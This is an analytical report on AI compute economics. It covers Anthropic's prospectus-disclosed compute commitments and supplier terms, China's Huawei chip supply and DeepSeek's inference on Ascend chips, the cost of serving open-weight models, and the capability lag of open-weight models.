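The ratio rose in the first half of the year because Anthropic had ordered its capacity in advance, and revenue grew faster than the cost of that capacity. It fell in the third quarter because Anthropic needed more than it had ordered. Short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute and cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, according to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the short-term price was about 50 per cent higher, the premium alone would account for the fall in the ratio. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts had a smaller effect. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they reduced revenue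 by about $600 million, without which the ratio would have been 1.78.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It would have made a profit in the third quarter without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

The compute figure includes research, so the ratio is not a profit margin on serving customers. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of the tokens Anthropic served to customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion. If all of that was compute, serving took 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion compute bill and left $6.5 billion for research and other uses. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

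The true share for serving may have been higher than 27 per cent if Anthropic records some inference, such as use by non-paying customers, under other headings. But it was probably well below Epoch AI's estimate of about 40 per cent for 2025, and below OpenAI's share that year. Revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while serving costs rose by only 135 per cent.

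### What the totals count

Press figures for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $517 billion to $900 billion, partly because the reports count different things and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The lowest figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which appeared before the prospectus. Forlini adds $417 billion of signed deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. She dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but that cannot be right, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started.

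Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. The cloud figure includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The four contracts add up to that amount only if SpaceX's share is the maximum Anthropic might spend. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion, which is close to the sum of three figures in the first version of the prospectus: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and about $245 billion added later. Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap, so they cannot simply be added.

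Anthropic left its total blank in that version and filled it in on 2 November. The total was $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure", and included those signed after 30 September. The $900.9 billion figure updates the same measure and is the best single figure. It excludes the TPU estimate, which would take the total above $1 trillion.

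Anthropic may not have to pay all of the disclosed sums. Some are minimum payments, but others depend on what suppliers deliver or belong to agreements that either side can cancel (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

The payments are also spread over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. That is three times the annual rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

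### Terms by supplier

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
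| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery and use |
| Chip leases for Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years | – |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are due "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The suppliers are paid only as they provide the capacity, so a late data centre delays their revenue. The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, according to Sean. That is not far below Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter, which was running at $39 billion a year.

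To use so many suppliers, Anthropic runs its models on four kinds of accelerator: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its "orchestration layer", software that took years to build, assigns work to chips across the different clouds. This lets Anthropic use whatever capacity becomes available and run each job on the cheapest suitable hardware. It also helps Anthropic negotiate new contracts, but is less useful for getting out of existing ones, because they can include minimum spending commitments. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon to Google and its spending with Amazon fell below the minimum, it would pay Google for the work and still owe Amazon the shortfall.

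### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and now develops models through a subsidiary, SpaceXAI. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of the larger Colossus 2. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

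Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. If the $1.25 billion covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5. The true price is lower because the $1.25 billion also covers the capacity in Colossus 2.

Anthropic signed more agreements with SpaceX up to October. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is almost the rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

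The SpaceX agreements are also the easiest of the large contracts to leave. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. But SpaceX could also give notice if it wanted the chips for its own models or found a customer who would pay more, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace a large part of its capacity.

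### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to replace its expensive short-term capacity with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners, including the data-centre developer Fluidstack, secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips inside them. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its compute spending and to be cheaper in the long run.

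Very little of this appears as investment in Anthropic's accounts. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $321.4 billion of leases that have yet to start. The landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies pay for construction. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a retail chain whose 20-year lease lets a developer borrow the money for a shopping centre.

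Anthropic secures data-centre capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to its prospectus. Waiting to order these chips is valuable because they are the largest part of the cost (about two-thirds at Stargate UAE, by the rough estimate above) and improve quickly. Anthropic can also put any of its four kinds of chip into a finished building. If demand falls short before it orders them, it will have to pay for an empty building but not for the hardware.

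The longest commitments are for buildings and power. Some have initial terms of 20 years, compared with five for the chip leases, and their prices rise every year. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it does not use it, and at sites with their own gas-fired power stations it must also cover uncapped fuel costs. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's electricity contract and promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

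### What happens if customers leave

Anthropic's customers have made much shorter commitments than Anthropic has made to its suppliers. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue in the next three months. Anthropic's own purchase commitments were then about 25 times as large as its customers'. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would narrow the gap.

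Suppose revenue had been a quarter lower in the third quarter of 2026, with all costs unchanged:

| Billions of dollars | Actual | With a quarter less revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 | 12.72 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 9.86 | 9.86 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Left after compute | 7.10 | 2.86 |
| Other operating costs | 7.66 | 7.66 |
| Operating loss | 0.57 | 4.81 |

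The ratio of revenue to compute costs falls by 25 per cent, but the money left after compute falls by 60 per cent. At the second quarter's costs, the same drop in revenue would take the ratio from 2.06 to 1.55. A company with a ratio of *r* can lose a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of its revenue before it can no longer pay for its compute. That fraction was 51 per cent in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third.

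However, compute costs will not stay fixed. If revenue held steady at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would earn $67.8 billion over the next 12 months, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes for compute. To keep the ratio of revenue to compute costs at 1.72, its revenue would have to grow by just under 8 per cent a month. Revenue grew by almost 14 per cent a month between the second and third quarters, so growth could slow considerably without lowering the ratio.

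Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the money from its November listing. If revenue fell by 25%, the company would be about $20 billion short of the year's commitments, before salaries and other costs. It could cover that shortfall for several years, but not if payments rise to $117 billion a year and revenue does not rise too.

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so it has to choose an amount before it knows how fast its revenue will grow. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says this is hard because small differences in growth compound, making the range of outcomes one to two years ahead "really, really wide". Revenue that grows 14 per cent a month multiplies by almost five in a year, while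 revenue that grows 5 per cent a month increases by only 80 per cent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects growth to be higher about nine times out of ten. Commitments have since risen at least eightfold. Revenue has grown almost as fast, from an annual rate of $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $68 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic may still be following the same rule. But the commitments now depend on growth continuing from a much higher base, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, according to its prospectus.

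### Could Anthropic resell or reuse the capacity?

One reply is that spare compute would not go to waste. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Axios reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve and has underestimated its needs. A developer with more chips than it needs can also rent them to its rivals, as SpaceX has done.

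Using the chips for research is the easier of the two alternatives. Anthropic owes the minimum payments however it uses the chips, so it could move them overnight from serving customers to running experiments. Research already seems to take most of its compute, and better models might win customers back. But experiments bring in no revenue while they run, so the ratio would still fall to 1.29 in the example above, and Anthropic would have to pay for the extra research out of its savings.

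Resale would bring in money, but Anthropic is in a weaker position than SpaceX, which owns its data centres. None of the exit terms in the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts covers weak demand, so Anthropic would still owe the minimums and would have to find another user for the capacity. Its suppliers also sell computing and would compete for the same buyers. Anthropic could instead cut its own prices to attract more work for the chips, but existing customers would then pay less too.

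The value of spare capacity also depends on why customers left. If they moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more chips and might pay well for Anthropic's. If businesses were using less AI overall, every operator would have spare chips and the price would fall. Anthropic might then recover only a fraction of the cost of capacity it had leased at 2026 prices.

Cancelling the SpaceX agreements would be more reliable than either. In the worked example, Anthropic loses $4.2 billion of revenue a quarter. At full delivery, it will be paying SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, so giving up less than half of that capacity would make up for the loss. Anthropic pays a higher price for short-term compute in return for the right to cancel, which gives it considerable protection against a fall in demand while these agreements last. It will have less protection later if it replaces them with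 long leases under Anthropic Direct.

### Suppliers as investors, customers and rivals

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and develop models of their own. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that they could put their own needs first when compute is scarce, and that as suppliers they can learn about Anthropic's plans. They have little say as shareholders. The filing states that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes.

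In 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Anthropic will return some of this money to them as payment for computing, which makes it harder to tell how much independent demand there is for their clouds. Even if Anthropic received the full amounts, Google's money would cover only a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, and Amazon's would cover less than a fifth of its minimum payments to Amazon, so most of the payments have to come from customers or other investors.

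Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, provides credit instead of cash. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent on Broadcom's chips by issuing notes, a form of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years, the length of a chip lease.

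Under these arrangements, funding would be at greatest risk of delay when Anthropic needed it most. Google can delay some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, as it would if many customers left. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones, so slow data centre construction could also delay payments.

Outsiders can only partly check how these companies depend on one another. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships. Both sides name only four of them. Akamai, for example, reports a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

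None of this has stopped Anthropic from getting capacity so far. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

### Five developers and the rest of the world's compute

Anthropic started with less compute than its main rivals. Epoch AI estimates the total compute that each of five leading developers was using for research and inference in December 2025. To avoid counting chips twice, it excludes chips that Google rents to others, including Anthropic, from Google DeepMind's figure. The last column compares each median with Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

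| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. DeepMind's range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Anthropic's estimate is based partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and partly on Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, which alone gave Anthropic about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

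Together, the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the world total. The world total is uncertain because new chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that installation takes one quarter. If it took two, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had just over half. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5 per cent of the world's compute.

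Even so, a very large amount of compute lay outside the leading developers. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute, but their AI laboratories probably used only around half of that. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Smaller developers, operators of open-weight models, and companies working on images, biology or robotics account for much of the rest.

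Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's compute. If the two started with a combined 20 per cent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. OpenAI's capacity did quadruple each year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and demand for open-weight models or a recovery by Google or Meta could prevent such growth.

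The evidence since May mostly supports the direction. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold. Anthropic's capacity grew more slowly than its spending because the company was paying more for short-term compute. The leading companies can also gain compute without anyone building more, as the SpaceX agreements show. Colossus 1 held about half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, and renting it would have raised Anthropic's capacity at that date by a quarter.

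If the two companies came to use nearly all of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity, total investment would have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

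## Running Chinese open-weight models at home and abroad

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. DeepSeek, which develops some of the best open-weight models, has had more trouble serving its own because it has been short of chips. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek warned when it released V4 that throughput would be limited until the second half of 2026, when it expected supplies of Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950.

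### Horinger and China's supply of chips

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's biggest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s. The world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much computing power.

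Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite images. They estimated the power available to the computers in each building from how much heat its cooling units could remove. They excluded one zone with too little cooling for AI servers, leaving four buildings with room for 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower helped them identify which buildings were running. For the three in operation, they assumed chips that Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2.

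Horinger is a poor guide to China's total computing capacity, because it has only about 11 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. But all 907,000 of those 910Cs are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, fewer than Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so their total computing capacity is higher.

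Electricity is not the main constraint. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Horinger site uses 170 megawatts for computing, which works out at about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. OpenAI's fleet had about 900,000 per gigawatt at the end of 2025.

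Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, its output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese manufacturers can supply for only about 240,000 of the chips. The others rely on smuggled memory, a stockpile from Samsung that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026, or a slower type of memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

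The Ascend 950 comes in two versions to make the most of this scarce memory. The 950PR uses the slower type, which reads 1.6 terabytes per second, and is meant for prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second and is better suited to decode. Both do about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which went on sale in 2022. The 950DT compares better on memory. It has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, half the B300's price, so the two would offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's more mature software probably still gives the B300 an advantage.

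### DeepSeek's traffic on Huawei chips

In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. The average request had about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream ran at about 138 tokens per second. For comparison, the middle tier of AA-AgentPerf requires 60 tokens per second, though that test uses V4-Pro, a heavier model.

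The short wait is largely due to the cache. An article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), reports that 97.2 per cent of input came from the cache, so an average request had fewer than 2,800 tokens left to prefill.

*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would earn back its purchase price in seven weeks. The real payback time would be longer, because chips are not always busy and DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, networks and electricity. The sample shows that Huawei's chips can serve a good model quickly and probably at a profit. How much of DeepSeek's traffic they carry is unclear, since "substantial" could mean a tenth or nearly all of it.

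Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, told the Science and Technology Daily that moving inference to Chinese chips could leave the more advanced chips free for developing the next models. That would help because, according to the South China Morning Post, the best Chinese models still depend on American chips for training.

### Shortages and chips abroad

DeepSeek needs a lot of capacity. In November, a product called DeepSeek Harness had 1.54 million daily users and processed 92 trillion tokens a day, according to a headline listed in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). That is about 60 million tokens per user a day, which only agents could plausibly use, mostly by rereading cached input.

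DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours, which is a mild form of rationing. Huawei has also had to choose between customers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company put off selling its AI chips worldwide in September. But by December, Huawei's cloud business was offering computing on the Ascend 950 to customers abroad, according to a TechNode headline.

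Chinese companies have also used American chips outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that US rules stopped them from buying Nvidia's best processors but not from renting time on them in other countries. In November 2026, the US export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this gap. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which would be in February 2027. It is unclear how much of the rented capacity served users and how much trained models.

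### The smallest server for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

An operator outside China can usually buy better chips than DeepSeek can, but it still needs enough memory for the whole model. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights would take up 0.8 terabytes. The actual total is somewhat higher, because *DeepSeek-V4* specifies four bits only for the routed experts, which make up most of the model. The table shows how much memory that leaves on servers with eight accelerators.

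| Accelerator | Total memory | Left after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 0.64 TB | Does not fit |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (128 GB) | 1.02 TB | 0.2 TB |
| Nvidia H200 (141 GB) | 1.13 TB | 0.3 TB |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (144 GB) | 1.15 TB | 0.35 TB |
| Nvidia B200 (192 GB) | 1.5 TB | 0.7 TB |
| Nvidia B300 (288 GB) | 2.3 TB | 1.5 TB |

Among Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, the H200 version is the smallest that holds the model. Four B300s have about the same total memory, so half of an eight-chip B300 server would also hold it.

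Only part of the remaining memory is available for conversations. At about 10,000 bytes per token, 0.7 terabytes should hold 70 million tokens of KV cache, but Quilici and colleagues found room for only 22 million on eight B200s. Working space and duplicate data presumably take up some of the rest. If the same share is usable on eight H200s, they would hold about 10 million tokens, or roughly 110 requests of 88,000 tokens each.

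The server would become too slow well before it ran out of memory. In AA-AgentPerf, each H200 could serve only 1.4 coding agents on V4-Pro at an acceptable speed, so eight could serve about 11. Better software settings might raise that number. An operator that needs less capability can use V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives instructions for running it on a single Huawei server with eight 64-gigabyte chips.

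An operator also needs engineers, because new models do not always run well on existing software. Nvidia's own serving program handled V4 poorly at first, and SemiAnalysis had to fix part of the program's code. The code DeepSeek released in December should help, since it supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. But DeepSeek has not released all of the software its own service uses for tasks such as sharing caches between machines, coordinating prefill and decode, and balancing load between copies of the model. An operator with one server can manage without this software, but a large operator would have to build its own or find substitutes.

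### How the cost per token falls as a server fills

A server costs the same to rent however few people use it. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect of this on a Microsoft Azure machine with two 96-gigabyte H100s, at $6.98 an hour for each chip. Patil tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B at 1 to 200 requests per second, with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens per request.

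A million output tokens cost anywhere from $0.21 to $15.25. Mixtral, the largest of the models and the only one that needed both chips, accounted for the highest figure, at one request per second. At 25 requests per second, its cost fell to $0.87. The calculation is simple:

*cost per million output tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)*

At one request per second, users ask for only 256 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost about $15 on a server that rents for $13.96 an hour. A faster server at the same price would not reduce the cost, because it would spend more time idle. By 25 requests per second, Mixtral had reached its limit of about 4,500 tokens per second, and more requests would only lengthen the queue. Across all configurations, tokens cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request per second as on a full server. Patil repeated the experiment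 on older A100s and found a smaller difference of 7 to 11.4 times.

These models are tiny next to V4-Pro, and an agent's requests are much longer, so the dollar figures do not apply to it directly, but sharing a server still lowers the cost per agent. If H200s cost the same per hour as Patil's H100s, eight would cost $56 an hour, or about $490,000 a year. A single agent would cost the full $56 an hour, while 11 agents sharing the server would cost about $5 an hour each. Newer chips lower the cost much further if there are enough users to fill them. A GB300 serves 57.5 agents, so at three times the H200's hourly price, each agent would cost about 36 cents an hour.

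### A university, a company and a national service

Suppose three organisations run V4-Pro on GB300s and, at the busiest time, one in ten of their users has a coding agent running. Bajarin puts the price of a 72-chip rack at about $4 million, or roughly $56,000 per chip.

| | University | Company | National service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Agents at the busiest time | 50 | 2,000 | 2 million |
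| GB300s needed | 4 | 35 | 35,000 |
| Cost of the chips | $220,000 | $1.9 million | $1.9 billion |
| Cost per user | $440 | $97 | $97 |

The university could serve its 50 agents with one chip, but it needs four to hold the weights, so it pays more than four times as much per user as the company. The difference would disappear at about 2,300 users, when the four chips would be fully used. Growing beyond that would barely lower the chip cost per user. The university's disadvantage is probably greater than this, because the GB300's score likely depends on the fast links within a full rack, and an engineer's salary is harder to spread over 500 people. These figures exclude sandboxes, storage and electricity.

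A small university could instead pay a host such as Fireworks per token. The host fills its servers with requests from many customers, so nobody pays for an idle machine. The university gives up some control, since its data leaves its own computers and the host decides which models to offer.

The national service costs no more per user than the company's, but it needs 35,000 chips, equivalent to about 87,000 H100s, or slightly more than the whole Horinger site. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which is not an open-weight service, shows how large a national service can become, with 345 million monthly users according to Everlyn and colleagues. If one in ten of them had an agent running at the same time, they would need about 600,000 GB300s, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, well above Huawei's total output for 2026. Few chatbot users run coding agents today, so this figure represents potential demand.

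### How far open-weight models lag behind

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model that an outside operator could download in early December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared only publicly available models, using a general index from Artificial Analysis, and found that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

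Other estimates are mostly longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January on its own capabilities index. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the paper's test in October. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

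Timing accounts for part of the difference. Raschka's figure is for a single day, 29 days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag was 64 days at that release and grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the meantime. An average over several months, like Epoch AI's, includes longer waits between releases. Epoch AI's estimate also predates both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

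The measured lag also depends on the test. Open-weight models are further behind in some fields than on general indexes, which combine many skills. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

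A lag in months also does not measure how much better the newest closed model is. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. Developers may reach a given score privately before releasing a model, so the lag behind their best internal models is probably longer than any of these estimates. For most users outside the laboratories, a reasonable estimate of the lag is three to four months for general ability and six or seven for some specialised tasks.

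### Do open weights widen access?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that open models let people own AI systems they could not have rented. Its examples include speech models for the Māori language, an app that diagnoses crop diseases offline on a farmer's phone, and a national model built on Swiss public supercomputers. Most of these are specialised or small, so they are better evidence for the value of local control than for access to the frontier. Mozilla's stronger evidence for access is that the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60 per cent of the price. Cloutier and colleagues also think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

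The opposing view is that total computing power matters more than having the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it had far more chips and better ones. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, give each user more computing power and still have chips left for research.

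Both arguments hold, but for different numbers of users. A university or company serving up to tens of thousands of users needs between a few chips and a few dozen, which it can buy or rent. Open weights save it the enormous cost of developing a model and leave it only a few months behind the frontier. An operator running millions of agents at once needs tens of thousands of the newest chips, and free weights do little to help it get them. DeepSeek had the weights of V4 before anyone else and still had to limit its service. A host such as Fireworks falls between the two. It can serve a large market with other developers' models, but only because it has access to a large fleet of chips.

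Open weights limit a developer's ability to cut off access. The developer of a closed model can raise prices, refuse customers or retire the version they depend on. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a copy of V4-Pro that a company runs on its own chips. An organisation that normally buys its tokens from a host also benefits, because it can move to another host that offers the same model. However, some developers' licences restrict how their downloadable models can be used.

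### What happens if developers stop releasing weights

Some developers already keep some of their models closed. Epoch AI's table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service, although Alibaba releases the weights of many other Qwen models. Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

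If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, operators could keep running the ones they had already downloaded, and their costs would fall as chips improved. But those models would soon look outdated. If Chinese developers alone stopped, Amazon's Ergo would become the best new open-weight model, and the lag on Raschka's index would grow from about three months to six. If every developer stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month.

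Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models on the length of the agent tasks they can complete, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued for a year with no new open weights, closed models could handle tasks about eight times as long as open models could. Organisations with simple, stable uses might not mind, but those competing on the quality of their agents would have to go back to buying access from closed developers, even if they had plenty of chips.

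Hosts would find it hard to train replacements, because a new frontier model requires years of experiments as well as a final training run. New weights therefore depend on developers that can still afford research, and most of the best ones are in China. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the US government and American laboratories acting in November against the smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and training on the output of American models that had helped these developers. He depicts the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. If he is right, the restrictions would also leave the best open-weight models available to American hosts and their customers further behind the frontier.
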